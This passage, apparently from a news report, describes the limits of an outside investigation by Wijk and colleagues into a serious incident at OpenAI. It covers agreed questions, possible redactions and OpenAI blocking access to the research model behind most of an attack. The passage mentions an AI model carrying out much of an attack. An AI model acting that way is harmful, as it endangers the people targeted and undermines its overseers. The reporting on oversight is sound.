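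So far, nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how well the new defences work. Wijk and colleagues investigated seven agreed questions, none of them about the quality of the safeguards or of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. The investigators could do neither with the research model behind most of this attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.
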